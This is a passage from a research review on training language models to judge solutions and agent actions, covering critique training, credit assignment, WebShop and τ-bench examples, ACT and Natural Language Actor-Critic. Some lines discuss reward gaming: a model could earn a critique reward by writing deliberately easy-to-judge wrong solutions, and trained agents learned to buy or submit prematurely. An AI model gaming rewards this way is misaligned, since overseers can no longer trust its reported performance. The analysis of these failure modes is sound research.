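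The Critique-Coder experiment controls for the amount of practice, because the version without judging saw the same problems in the same training setup. The version with 20% judging exercises still did better. One reason may be that the model learns more from hard problems by judging solutions than by writing them. Qwen3-4B failed about 47% of the training problems in all four of its attempts, and it may learn little from a group of failed programs, although partial credit for passing some tests helps. Its verdicts on a finished program can still be right or wrong even when it cannot write a correct program itself, so it can still learn from judging. If this is the main cause, replacing the hardest problems with judging exercises should work better than replacing a random 20%.

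**Exposure to candidate answers.** A model learning to judge reads other solutions during training and might pick up methods from them. The format-only version of the image model read the same pairs of answers and improved very little, so reading them isn't enough to produce the improvement. In the mathematics experiment, the candidates were the model's own solutions, so they contained no outside methods. Outside solutions may still have helped Critique-Coder, since even a weaker coding model will solve some problems that the policy can't.

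**Overlap between training and test tasks.** To say which of two answers about an image is better, a model usually has to look at the image and work out the answer. Wang and colleagues think their training improved perception in this way. Compared with format training, judging raised the average on general image questions from 57.4 to 60.7, and on video questions from 49.5 to 53.2, although the training data contained only still images. Overlap can't explain Critique-Coder's lead over ordinary training, because both versions used the same problems and the ordinary version had more practice at the task in the coding tests.

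Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that skill at judging helps a model while it solves a problem. They took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes, and asked models to continue. The model trained to judge reached the right answer significantly more often than the untrained model, while practice at solving helped only slightly. Reasoning length is less reliable evidence, because researchers have interpreted both shorter and longer reasoning as signs of better checking. Chen and colleagues' 7B judge used about a quarter as many words as the solver, which they attribute to less pointless checking. Critique-Coder's reasoning grew longer, which Ruan and colleagues take as a sign of more reflection. Both explanations could be right.

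### Judging each step while solving

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, combine judging and solving in a single output. After each step of a mathematics solution, the model writes a short critique of that step and a score of 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. It first learns this pattern from about 5,000 examples with critiques by GPT-5, then trains with GRPO on three rewards:

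- 1 if the final answer is correct
- 1 if the critique's score for the final answer matches whether that answer is correct
- the share of steps followed by a properly formatted critique, with a small weight

The critique reward applies only to the words in the critiques. Without this restriction, a model could earn the reward by writing solutions that are easy to judge, including obviously wrong ones. Practice at judging can still affect the solutions, either because the same weights produce both solutions and critiques or because the model writes each new step after critiquing the earlier ones.

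The 1.5B model solved 41.2% of problems across five tests before training, 39.1% after the supervised stage and 48.4% after reinforcement learning. When the researchers told the trained model to leave out the critiques, it solved 48.5%. So reading its own critiques made almost no difference to the final model's score, and any benefit from practice at writing them must come from changes to its weights.

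It isn't clear that practice at critiquing improved the model's own answers. The first 450 steps of reinforcement learning rewarded only answers and format, which could account for much of the improvement. Xu and colleagues also trained a version without the critique reward, but they compare only its critiques, not its solutions, with the full model's. The critique reward raised the share of wrong final answers that the model rejected from 21% to 43%, but lowered the share of correct ones it accepted from 96% to 90%. The team also tried using the model's scores for individual steps as an extra reward for the solution. First-attempt accuracy rose by 1.2 points, but the chance of at least one success in eight attempts fell by 0.5 points, and they don't consider this a reliable gain.

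### Learning to predict a critique

A model can also learn from critiques by predicting what a critic will write. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, call this method RLTF-FM. During training, Llama-3.1-8B answers a question, Qwen3-235B writes a critique, and Llama tries again. Alongside the usual reward for correct answers, Llama learns to predict the critique from the question and its own answer. Training maximises

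(expected reward over both attempts) − λ × (average of −log p(critique | question, answer))

where p is the probability that Llama gives to the critique, and λ sets the weight of this extra task. The second part is supervised learning, so Llama receives no reward for judging well. When the training is over, the researchers test Llama's first attempts, with no critic present.

The table gives first-attempt accuracy in percent. The model must work out who is lying in Knights and Knaves and find the quickest route in Shortest Path.

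| Training | Knights and Knaves | Shortest Path | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 3.4 | 37.6 |
| GRPO, one attempt | 37.3 | 38.5 | 52.6 |
| GRPO, with critique and second attempt | 35.2 | 38.4 | 52.3 |
| RLTF-FM | 88.0 | 90.5 | 56.7 |

Practice at revising with a critique did not improve first attempts on these three tasks, but practice at predicting the critique helped a great deal with the puzzles and somewhat with mathematics. Song and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the untrained model succeeds. If it succeeds with probability ε, training on rewards alone needs roughly 1/ε attempts to get a useful signal, which is about 17 for Knights and Knaves. A critique gives the model something to learn from after every failure. Their mathematical analysis also suggests that predicting critiques can teach the model features of the problem that it would barely learn from rare successes.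 The analysis assumes that all attempts come from the untrained model, so it applies mainly to early training.

Some of the improvement probably comes from the critic's knowledge. Qwen3-235B is far larger than Llama-3.1-8B, and its critiques can point out errors that Llama would never have found. A companion method that used the same critiques, but never trained Llama to predict them, supports this explanation. It trained Llama to produce its revised answers without seeing the critique first, and Llama reached 80% on Knights and Knaves and 83% on Shortest Path.

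Song and colleagues also tried a revision reward for Llama's critiques of its own answers. In mathematics, the reward barely changed how much Llama improved by critiquing and revising its answers at test time. Adding the prediction task produced a significant improvement. Like CTRL's untrained critic, an 8B model may write too few useful critiques for a reward to reinforce.

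## How judging an action differs from judging a finished answer

A critic reads a program, a proof or a chat reply after it is complete, but an agent's critic may have to judge a click or a tool call while the task is still under way. A click that looks sensible can still be a mistake, because its value depends on what happens afterwards.

### The value of an action

Researchers usually model an agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step t:

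- the environment is in a state sₜ, which includes everything that affects what can happen next
- the agent receives an observation oₜ, which may reveal only part of the state
- the agent chooses an action aₜ using its history hₜ, meaning the earlier observations and actions plus the current observation
- the environment pays a reward rₜ and moves to a new state with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

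"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, however the agent got there. The value of an action is the total reward to expect after taking it, if the policy π chooses every later action:

Q^π(hₜ, aₜ) = E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …]

If the only reward is 1 for completing the task and γ is 1, Q is the chance of success after the action. Averaging Q over the actions the policy might choose gives V^π(hₜ), which a value function estimates. An action with Q above V is better than the policy's average choice.

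The value of an action, like that of a half-written program, depends on the policy that continues from it, so the same action can be good for one agent and bad for another.

### Four test environments

Many experiments on agents use one or more of these simulated environments.

- *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns household chores into text. To put a hot potato on the countertop, an agent may have to search several drawers and cabinets, heat the potato in the microwave and then carry it to the right place.
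- In *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an agent looks for a described product among 1.18 million real ones. It searches, opens product pages, selects options such as size and colour, and clicks Buy.
- *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) has 30 kinds of task from elementary school science, such as wiring a metal fork into a circuit to find out whether it conducts electricity.
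- In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer service agent talks to a customer simulated by a language model and changes records in a database, following written company rules. A program compares the final database with the correct one. *J-tau* (2026) reports that the benchmark still contains some tasks that are unsolvable or have no single correct result.

### Buying now or checking the size

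In one WebShop task, the instruction is to buy easy-to-install white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high. A trained agent searched, opened a product page and clicked Buy without choosing a size. The purchase ended the task with a reward of 0.2, so the product probably missed other requirements too. A person with the same instruction searched twice, chose the 66-by-66 option and received a reward of 1.0.

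The reward for a purchase is

r = r_type × (matching attributes + matching options + 1 if the price is within the limit) / (required attributes + required options + 1)

where r_type is low if the product is the wrong kind of thing. Suppose an agent has found shades with both required attributes and an acceptable price, but hasn't chosen a size. Clicking Buy now earns (2 + 0 + 1) / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.75. Checking the sizes first earns nothing in itself. A careful policy then chooses the right size and buys the shades 90% of the time, and otherwise gets lost and buys nothing, so for that policy checking is worth 0.9. A weaker policy completes the purchase only half the time. For that policy checking is worth 0.5, which is less than buying at once.

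The ranking changes again if only a perfect match counts, as in WebShop's success rate. Buying now is then worth 0, and checking is better for both policies. A critic could still find no false statement in "These shades match the description and cost less than the limit, so I will buy them."

The agents in the original WebShop experiments learned to buy early. Reinforcement learning cut their average attempt from 9.4 steps to 4.8 and raised their average score from 59.9 to 62.4. But their score for choosing the right options fell from 45.2 to 38.9 (human experts scored 73.9), and their success rate fell slightly, from 29.1% to 28.7%.

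### Delayed outcomes and missing labels

Credit assignment means working out which actions were responsible for an outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the problem and explains why it is harder for agents. A solution to a mathematics problem is a single piece of writing that runs from about 500 tokens (word pieces) to more than 30,000. Agents often take 10 to 100 turns or more, and in one software engineering setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the training method GRPO uses only a reward at the end, a wrong tool call at turn 3 of a failed attempt gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

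*PEARL* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that an agent's performance depends on which parts of a failed attempt are penalized in training. Its method restarts an agent from saved points, finds where a worse attempt first differs from a better one, and increases the penalty for kinds of decision that keep recurring in the worse attempts. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated applications, a 4B model trained this way completed 57.7% of the normal tasks and 31.0% of the harder ones. When the team moved the same extra penalties to random words in the same failed attempts, the model completed only 49.2% and 25.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

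Training a critic to judge actions is hard partly because environments rarely label each step. ScienceWorld gives partial credit for subgoals such as turning on the stove, but τ-bench gives a reward only at the end. An agent in τ-bench can earn the full reward even if it broke the rules by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm. A successful outcome therefore doesn't show that every action was right, and a failed attempt usually contains many reasonable actions.

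*AgentProcessBench* (2026) has people label the steps of agents that use tools, with a neutral label for exploration that neither helps nor harms. Language models asked to judge the same steps leaned towards positive labels and had trouble telling neutral exploration from errors. Counting correct steps can also be misleading, because weaker agents sometimes had a higher share of them after stopping early and so avoiding a chain of later errors.

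### Hidden state

A critic reading a program can see all of it, but a critic of an agent usually sees only the agent's text record, and often just the last few steps. In ScienceWorld, objects in a closed cupboard are invisible until the agent opens it. In τ-bench, neither the agent nor the customer can see the database directly, and the customer can't see the agent's database calls.

When an agent can't see the full state of its environment, it is easy to confuse a bad decision with bad luck. If the agent looks for a knife in the most likely drawer and finds it empty, the search was still sensible. A critic that learns only from the result may discourage such searches.

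The problem can be worse than noise. Zhang proves that a text record may not even show whether an action helps or harms on average. Suppose an experienced shop clerk gives half the customers a refund and half an exchange, judging by their tone of voice, and always chooses something that satisfies them. The log records only the action and the result, so every case is a success. A refund might have satisfied everyone and an exchange only half the customers, or the reverse. The log would be the same either way, so it can't show which action is better on average.

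This matters most for demonstrations by experts who can see more than the log contains. But if an agent chooses actions using only the recorded text, and tries both actions in the same situation, enough attempts will show which one works better on average.

### Mistakes that last

An action in a multi-turn task can change the situation the agent faces next. A rude message in τ-bench may draw a different reply from the customer, and a wrong click in WebShop leads to a different page. A critic judging a later step therefore has to distinguish a bad action from the best one available in a situation that was already bad. The policy also reaches new situations as training changes its behaviour, so the critic's training data can go out of date.

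Some actions also rule out later ones. In the retail part of τ-bench, an agent can cancel or modify a pending order only once, and return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. An agent that starts with the exchange does something she asked for, but it can no longer make the return, so it fails the task.

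ScienceWorld has physical versions of the same problem. A plant dies if nobody waters it, and a burning object turns to ash unless someone puts it out.

### Comparing two actions

A developer can compare two finished answers by grading both. To compare two actions fairly, the developer has to restore the environment to the same state, take each action in turn and let the same policy finish both attempts. The difference in value between actions a and a′ is

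Δ = E[reward after a − reward after a′ | same starting state, same policy afterwards]

Giving the transcript back to the model restores the text of the interaction but not the state of the website or database. WebShop's pages respond predictably, so repeating the clicks should recover the earlier state. A τ-bench database is also easy to copy, but the simulated customer may answer differently the next time. On a live website, the developer usually can't return to an earlier state.

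Even with a perfect copy of the state, trying two actions once each is weak evidence of which is better. In the original τ-bench tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks in a single try, but its chance of succeeding at the same task in all eight tries was only about 25%. Suppose action a leads to success 60% of the time and action b 50%. If the developer tries each once, there is a 30% chance that only a succeeds and a 20% chance that only b does. So when just one action succeeds, it is the worse one 40% of the time. It takes about 200 attempts with each action for the ten-point gap to reach twice its standard error.

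### How false alarms add up

If a critic wrongly rejects 10% of correct finished answers, and it judges each step of an agent's work with the same error rate and independent errors, a sound 20-step attempt has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of getting through without an objection. A sound 64-step attempt has a 0.1% chance. To pass 90% of sound 20-step attempts, the critic would have to object to only about one good step in 200.

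A critic's errors are probably not independent in practice. If its false alarms are all triggered by one agent's style, they will be concentrated in fewer attempts, and more of the other attempts will pass. A lenient critic raises fewer false alarms but misses more real mistakes, and one undetected wrong purchase can be enough to fail a task. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests for false alarms by giving judges tool-use attempts constructed to contain no errors, so any objection is a false positive.

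### The argument against transfer

These differences suggest that a critic trained on finished answers will not learn to judge actions well. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. Training on finished answers rewards a critic for verdicts it can reach from the text in front of it.
2. The value of an action also depends on hidden state, later events and the policy that acts next.
3. Judging finished answers gives a critic little practice at predicting these things.
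4. A model doesn't get much better at predictions that its training never rewarded.
5. Training on finished answers will therefore do little to improve a critic's judgement of actions.

The argument starts from a well-supported description of existing training. Its claim about unrewarded predictions is the easiest to doubt, since practice judging programs also improved Critique-Coder's answers to logic puzzles.

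ScienceWorld provides some support for that claim. In its 2022 experiments, models could easily answer questions about the conductivity of known materials but struggled to test an unknown one. An agent with 1.5 million parameters that practised in the environment did better than an 11-billion-parameter model that had learned from science questions and expert demonstrations instead. Small models still show this kind of gap. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B completed 4.2% of ScienceWorld tasks with a simple prompt and 66.5% after training with the paper's reinforcement learning method. But these results concern taking actions, and recognising a good action may be easier than thinking of one.

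### Replies to the argument

A critic can spot many mistakes without predicting what will happen later. For example, it can see that an agent has just typed the wrong order number or is about to buy shades without choosing a size. Even the "only once" rule for returns is written in the instructions τ-bench gives the agent. Checking an action against written requirements is much like checking a finished answer.

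*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) supports this reply with tests of language models that judge computer-using agents. The best judge, GPT-5.6-Sol with maximum reasoning, scored 97.0 at identifying the subgoal of each step, compared with 98.4 for people. It also came within 3.3 points of people at judging whether the agent had completed its subgoals. This result is more favourable than AgentProcessBench's, perhaps because the model is newer or because completed subgoals are often visible on screen. Whether a step was progress is more ambiguous. If an agent adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, a judge can reasonably answer yes or no.

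Judging an action is most like judging a finished answer after the attempt has ended, when a critic can read the whole trajectory as one long answer and see results such as a customer's complaint or a failed search. Early steps affect later ones in a mathematics solution too, so a critic that can find the wrong line in a proof might also find the wrong click in a transcript. The two tasks are less alike before the action is taken, because its consequences are still unknown. Even a full transcript doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had done something else.

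The base model may already have enough knowledge about the consequences of actions before critic training. Its training text covers shops, refunds and burnt food, so it can predict that clicking Buy will complete a purchase. Critic training may only need to teach it to use that knowledge carefully. This seems plausible for ordinary events, but general knowledge doesn't include which drawer contains the knife or how often a particular policy gets stuck on a product page.

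The argument is therefore strongest for choices between two reasonable actions whose effects appear much later, and weakest for plain errors. A critic trained on finished answers could get better at catching wrong order numbers without getting better at deciding when to stop searching and buy.

### Language critics and value functions

A value function learns from what happened when a policy acted, so its training reflects later events and the policy's own weaknesses. But it often needs many attempts to learn something that a language critic could read in the instructions.

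A value function can also predict outcomes reasonably well without being able to choose between actions. Liu, Kai and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld and WebShop. They tried several actions from the same point, ran each to the end several times, and checked whether a PPO value function ranked the actions in the same order as the results. The further the decision was from the end of the task, the closer the function's ranking came to chance. The function may have learned that most attempts in a given situation succeed without learning which action makes success more likely.

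Their method, SCALE, trains the value function to predict the chance of eventual success, pₜ, as well as the future reward. The basic credit for an action is the change it causes in that prediction:

δₜ = pₜ₊₁ − pₜ

At the end of the attempt, the actual result, 1 or 0, replaces the prediction. Suppose the predicted chance of success is 0.4 and rises to 0.7 when the agent opens a suitable product page. The agent then buys the product without choosing a size and fails, so the two actions get credits of +0.3 and −0.7. SCALE also adds later changes to an earlier action's credit, multiplying the next change by λ, the one after by λ², and so on. With λ at 0.5, opening the page gets 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05. With λ at 1, it gets 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, because the drop caused by the later mistake counts in full.

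With Qwen3-8B, using only the immediate change and ignoring later ones lowered the AppWorld score from 49.1 to 31.1, probably because an action's effects may take several steps to appear in the predictions.

SCALE gives its success credit less weight when the predictions are unreliable. If half the attempts succeed, always predicting 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 0.25. A predictor with an error of 0.15 reduces that by 40%. SCALE multiplies two measures of this improvement. If the predictions are right on average, the two measures are equal, so the weight is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

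With Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary PPO succeeded on 80.4% of ALFWorld tasks, 24.0% of ScienceWorld tasks and 68.7% of WebShop tasks. SCALE reached 97.4%, 66.5% and 83.8%, 2.2 to 4.1 points above the best competing method on each. Some of its lead over PPO may come from something other than predicting success. On AppWorld, a version of SCALE without success prediction scored 39.9, while PPO, which also lacks it, scored 26.7.

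*FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) improves a value function by running extra attempts from selected points in a task. The new estimate at each point averages the function's prediction with the results of those attempts, counting the prediction as one observation. If the function predicts an 80% chance of success but one of three attempts from that point succeeds, the new estimate is (0.8 + 1) / 4 = 0.45.

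FOCUS makes its extra attempts at the points where they should reduce the error most. Suppose the value function predicted an 80% chance of success at two points, and the agent has continued once from each. The method's formula gives the point where the agent failed six times the priority of the point where it succeeded.

The table compares FOCUS with GRPO and with VinePPO, which estimates values from extra attempts without training a value function. All three had the same limit on generated text per training step. In DeonticBench, agents apply legal rules to cases. In BrowseComp-Plus, they carry out long searches through a fixed set of documents, and in LocBench, they identify which files need changing to resolve a software issue. Scores are in percent.

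| Qwen3.5-9B | DeonticBench | BrowseComp-Plus | LocBench, top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.9 | 29.7 | 62.1 |
| GRPO | 52.4 | 48.2 | 70.1 |
| VinePPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 67.8 |
| FOCUS | 56.5 | 55.4 | 72.4 |

The 90% interval for FOCUS's lead over GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus runs from 2.4 to 12.1 points. On DeonticBench, choosing the restart points at random gave 52.7%, about the same as GRPO, so how the points are chosen seems to matter. A 27B model gained less, scoring 76.3% with FOCUS and 74.3% with GRPO.

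Late in training, the GRPO agents made far fewer tool calls and increasingly submitted an answer while there was still material to read, much as the WebShop agents had learned to buy early. FOCUS largely avoided this, but it needs points from which an agent can restart. All three of these tasks involve searching or reading material that doesn't change, and restarting would be much harder if the agent had already taken an action such as sending a refund.

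A language critic can help before there is any data on what follows an action, because it can read a refund rule, for example, and object the first time an agent is about to break it. But Zhang emphasises that the critic's opinion is only a proxy for the action's value until someone checks it against what happens when the policy continues. Even the critic that Hong and colleagues trained to predict what follows an action has to weigh several possible futures, because the same action can have different outcomes.

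## Training models to judge single actions

A developer can find out which of two actions is better by trying each many times from the same situation, but this is slow and, on a live website, usually impossible. *Agentic Critical Training* avoids the trials by assuming that an expert's action is better than the one the model would have taken. Hong and colleagues train a critic to predict what an action will lead to. Other researchers judge each action once the attempt is over and its outcome is known.

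### Picking the expert's action

Agentic Critical Training (ACT) starts from records of successful attempts by experts. In WebShop the records come from people, in ScienceWorld from the benchmark's official solutions, and in ALFWorld from an agent that another team had already trained. Suppose a user wants a men's shirt for less than $50, and the agent has opened a page for one that costs $55. In the record, the expert goes back to search again. One training step then works as follows.

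1. The untrained model reads the same situation and proposes an action of its own, such as choosing the colour black. If its proposal is identical to the expert's action, the developers drop the example.
2. The model under training sees the task, the last few observations and actions, the list of allowed actions, and the two candidates in random order.
3. It reasons about which candidate is the better next step, then writes out the chosen action between fixed tags. It does this eight times.
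4. A program scores the eight answers, and GRPO makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

The reward for each answer has three terms:

R = R_acc + R_adm + R_fmt

- R_acc is 1 if the chosen action matches the expert's, and 0 otherwise.
- R_adm is 0.1 if the action doesn't match but the environment allows it.
- R_fmt is −0.5 if the tags are missing.

If five of the eight answers pick the expert's action, two pick the other action and one lacks the tags, the rewards are 1, 0.1 and −0.5. GRPO turns these into advantages of about +0.74, −0.87 and −1.94. The 0.1 affects the advantages only in mixed groups like this one, because GRPO's scaling cancels it out when every answer names an allowed action in the right format.

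After the judging stage, the model learns to imitate the expert's actions by lowering −log π(a | s) for each expert action a in situation s. An optional final stage applies reinforcement learning to actions. In the first version of the paper, that stage also rewarded the model for matching the expert, so no reward depended on whether the model itself completed a task.

The judge answers with an action, in the same tags it will later use when acting, so judging is close to choosing an action from only two options. Going from this to acting is a much smaller step than going from a one-letter verdict on a program to writing one, which may explain why the judging stage alone makes a model a better agent.

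### What the judging stage adds

The main comparison is between two versions of Qwen3-8B. Both are trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning, but one goes through the judging stage first. ALFWorld and WebShop scores are the percentage of tasks completed. The ScienceWorld score is the agent's highest score in each attempt, out of 100, averaged over all attempts.

| Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
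|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 94.28 | 39.53 | 30.52 |
| Judging stage first | 96.19 | 42.80 | 34.63 |

All three scores rise slightly. ALFWorld has 140 test tasks in familiar rooms, so a gain of 1.9 points means fewer than three extra tasks completed. On WebShop's 500 tasks, the gain is about 16 tasks. The researchers averaged three runs of each test, but every run used the same trained models, so the averages don't show how much the scores would change if they trained the models again.

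The version with the judging stage also received more training. To test whether this alone could explain the gains, the researchers gave other models the same pairs of actions and later stages, and changed only how they learned from the pairs. One model learned by supervised training to output the expert's choice without reasoning. Another trained with DPO, with the expert's action as the preferred output. A third kept ACT's reward but had to choose without reasoning first.

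On ALFWorld's unseen rooms, which have new layouts and combinations of objects, the supervised version and ACT did about equally well. The supervised version completed 92.78% of tasks and ACT completed 91.54%, a gap of five attempts out of 402. ACT's central claim is that a model learns more by working out its own reasons than by copying answers. Such reasons should help most in new rooms, but on this test copying the right choice worked about as well.

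The paper also reports results for Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld. Qwen3-8B proposed all the alternative actions for this experiment, so the smaller model learned from another model's mistakes. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. Early Experience is an older method that carries out both the expert's action and the alternative, has the model explain the difference in results, and trains it to imitate the explanation.

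| Qwen3-4B | Familiar rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told to reason first | 50.7 | 29.9 |
| Judging stage only | 71.4 | 62.7 |
| Imitation | 85.0 | 83.6 |
| Early Experience | 88.6 | 88.1 |
| Judging, then imitation | 88.6 | 91.0 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 91.4 | 88.8 |
| Judging, imitation, then reinforcement learning | 92.1 | 91.8 |

The judging stage helps most when the only other training is imitation, and the model then completes ten more of the 134 tasks in unseen rooms. When reinforcement learning follows, the judging stage adds four completed tasks in unseen rooms and just one, out of 140, in familiar rooms. Reinforcement learning seems to teach much of what the judging stage teaches.

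Training on judging alone more than doubled the untrained model's score in unseen rooms, but the score remained well below that from imitation. Qwen3-8B also scored lower with the judging stage alone than with imitation on every test except ScienceWorld. In Critique-Coder's experiments, judging similarly worked better as an addition to ordinary training than as a replacement for it. The judging stage also slightly raised Qwen3-8B's scores on mathematics and science questions.

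Two ALFWorld attempts illustrate what the judging stage might add. An agent trained only by imitation tried to put a cloth in a cabinet, got the reply "Nothing happens" and repeated the action more than 30 times until the attempt ended. An agent trained with the full method had the same trouble putting a spoon on a dining table. After three failures, it reasoned that it was still at the sink and walked to the table. Expert records contain few failures, so imitation gives an agent little practice at recovering from them. But the second agent was also trained with reinforcement learning, and the tasks differed, so the recovery may not come from the judging stage.

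### Whether the reasons affect the choice

A model that judges actions can pick the right one first and make up a reason afterwards. The researchers tested for this on 400 pairs of ALFWorld actions held out of training. They let the model reason freely, made it choose without reasoning, or inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action as if the model had written it.

| | Original Qwen3-8B | After the judging stage |
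|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's action after its own reasoning | 45.00 | 86.50 |
| Picks it without reasoning | 46.25 | 80.75 |
| Picks it after an inserted wrong argument | 2.25 | 50.75 |
| Picks the action that the wrong argument favours | 81.75 | 28.25 |

The original model accepted almost any argument. The trained judge resisted the wrong argument about half the time, a large improvement. But the last two rows add up to only 79% for the trained judge, so in 21% of cases it chose neither candidate or gave no usable answer. Some of its resistance to the wrong argument was therefore confusion rather than good judgement.

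Inserting a wrong argument lowered the trained judge's accuracy by 36 points, so the written reasoning does influence its choice. But removing the reasoning entirely lowered accuracy by less than six points, so most of what the judge learned must work without being written down. It could be a quick sense of which action makes progress, or familiarity with the kind of action that experts take. In the second case, the judge would resemble the critic that rejects programs for their variable names and then looks for a bug.

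### When the alternative is just as good

ACT's labels depend on the assumption that the untrained model's actions are worse, on average, than the expert's. This is probably true, but training uses individual pairs of actions, and ACT removes one of the model's actions only if it is identical to the expert's. ACT doesn't measure how often the remaining actions are as good as the expert's.

Suppose a shopper wants a small black shirt. The expert clicks "black" and then "small", while the model proposes clicking "small" first. Both orders lead to the same purchase, but the model's action is labeled worse. Two search queries can also differ by a word and return the same products. In ALFWorld, an agent looking for a knife may have no reason to prefer one drawer to another.

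Such cases may be common. Even Qwen3-4B completed half of the familiar ALFWorld tasks without training, which it couldn't have done if most of its actions were mistakes. Hong and colleagues also note that many actions in failed attempts are still the best available. Removing identical proposals excludes the cases where the model chose the same action as the expert, but not those where it found a different good action.

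The trained judge's 86.5% accuracy doesn't show how many of the pairs were ties. If 27% were ties, a perfect judge that guessed on those would pick the expert's action 86.5% of the time. A judge could also get that score with no ties, by choosing wrongly on 13.5% of pairs.

If the expert picks randomly in tied cases, the wrong labels are only noise. The larger risk is that the expert has a habit, such as always picking the colour before the size, because a judge can then earn full reward by learning the habit. GRPO makes this more likely, because ties make up a growing share of the useful examples as the judge masters the other pairs. Learning the expert's habits might also help in the next stage, which trains the model to imitate the same expert, so part of ACT's benefit could be a head start on imitation.

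Sometimes the alternative is better than the expert's action. A successful record can include wasted steps, especially when the expert is another trained agent. A weak agent may also do better by buying at once than by following the expert's more careful route, as with the blackout shades. This problem should shrink as imitation makes the agent more like the expert.

In simulated environments, developers could remove many of the ties by carrying out both actions, as Early Experience already does, and dropping pairs that lead to the same situation. Pairs that differ only in the order of clicks would need a check two steps later. This would clean up the labels but still miss small differences in the chance of success.

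### Predicting what an action will lead to

Natural Language Actor-Critic, the method of Hong and colleagues, doesn't need an expert. After the agent proposes an action, the critic briefly predicts what will happen next, up to the task's success or failure. It then judges whether the action was the best one and, if not, describes how to improve it. The same language model, given a different prompt, uses the critique to write a better action.

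In one τ-bench example, a customer called Sofia Thomas asks for "a couple of exchanges". The agent finds a replacement for her vacuum cleaner, gets her approval and prepares to change the order. The critic predicts that this change will succeed but that her next request will fail, because an agent can modify a pending order only once. In the revised action, the agent first asks Sofia whether she wants to change anything else. The original action is a fine response to her last message, so a critic has to look ahead to find the fault.

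To learn such predictions, the critic adapts an old idea from reinforcement learning. A value function doesn't have to wait for the end of an attempt to learn what an action is worth. It can use the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action by what comes one step later:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the next action. The value function's estimate for the next step, plus the reward, becomes the target for its estimate of the current one. Hong and colleagues do the same with text:

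1. The agent takes an action, and the environment replies.
2. A slowly updated copy of the model reads the reply and predicts how the attempt will go from there.
3. The copy combines the actual reply and the prediction into one description, with more emphasis on the reply, and judges the action in light of it.
4. The critic, which sees only what the agent knew before the reply, learns to write that same description and judgement.

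If an attempt fails at the last step, the failure first appears in descriptions of that step. The critic then learns to predict it one step earlier, and so on back to the action that caused it. Meanwhile, the policy learns to produce the revised action from the original situation, without a critique in its input. This is supervised learning with the loss −log π(revised action | situation). The method uses rewards from the environment, but unlike ACT, it doesn't reward the critic for correct verdicts.

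This design lets the critic learn from old interactions. GRPO compares complete attempts by the current policy, so its data soon goes out of date. Each example stored for this critic contains only a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. The environment's reply remains accurate however the policy changes, and the model writes a new prediction from that point each time it uses the example. Hong and colleagues fill half of each training batch from storage, favouring examples where the critic's prediction was poor. This halves the number of new interactions they need.

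They trained two models on 2,500 τ-bench retail scenarios and tested them on 500 new retail scenarios and 500 from the airline domain, which was not part of the training. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, retail | Qwen2.5-7B, airline | QwQ-32B, retail | QwQ-32B, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 | 14 | 52 | 41 |
| GRPO | 32 | 11 | 49 | 39 |
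| Language critic picks the best of several actions | 29 | 19 | 51 | 36 |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic, new interactions | 42 | 22 | 56 | 43 |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic, half stored | 39 | 21 | 58 | 41 |

The smaller model scored ten points higher than with GRPO on retail tasks and came close to GPT-5, which scored 44% with prompting alone. The larger model scored four to six points higher than with PPO on retail tasks, and at most two points higher on airline tasks. The method gave no advantage over the best alternatives in mathematics, where the model takes only one action, so there is no later interaction to predict.

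In the version in the table's third row, a language critic ranks actions that the policy has sampled, and the policy learns to produce the top-ranked one. This version did no better than PPO on retail tasks, which shows that the critic is useful mainly because its text leads to actions the policy would rarely have tried, such as asking Sofia about her other requests.

The language critic forecasts success less accurately than a value function. Hong and colleagues had another model turn each critique into a probability of success, then measured explained variance, the share of the variation in results that the forecasts account for. On retail tasks, an untrained language critic scored 0.18, the trained one 0.33 and a value function trained on the same attempts 0.41. The comparison favours the value function, which was trained to do well on this measure. The test doesn't measure how well either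 critic ranks actions.

The critic could in principle consider several possible outcomes, but in these experiments it predicted only one. One prediction is enough when a rule makes the outcome certain, as with Sofia's order. Relying on one is riskier when a customer might react in several ways, because the critic may reject a good action over an unlikely bad outcome.

Training on outcomes can also teach the critic to write explanations that make outcomes seem more predictable than they were. The reasoning behind each target description was written with access to the environment's reply. For models that reason at length, Hong and colleagues therefore ask the model to rewrite that reasoning so that it seems to infer the outcome instead of citing it. If the agent opened a drawer and found it empty, the rewritten reasoning may suggest that the agent could have guessed this. Over many examples,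 the critic should learn how often drawers are empty, but individual explanations may still be invented.

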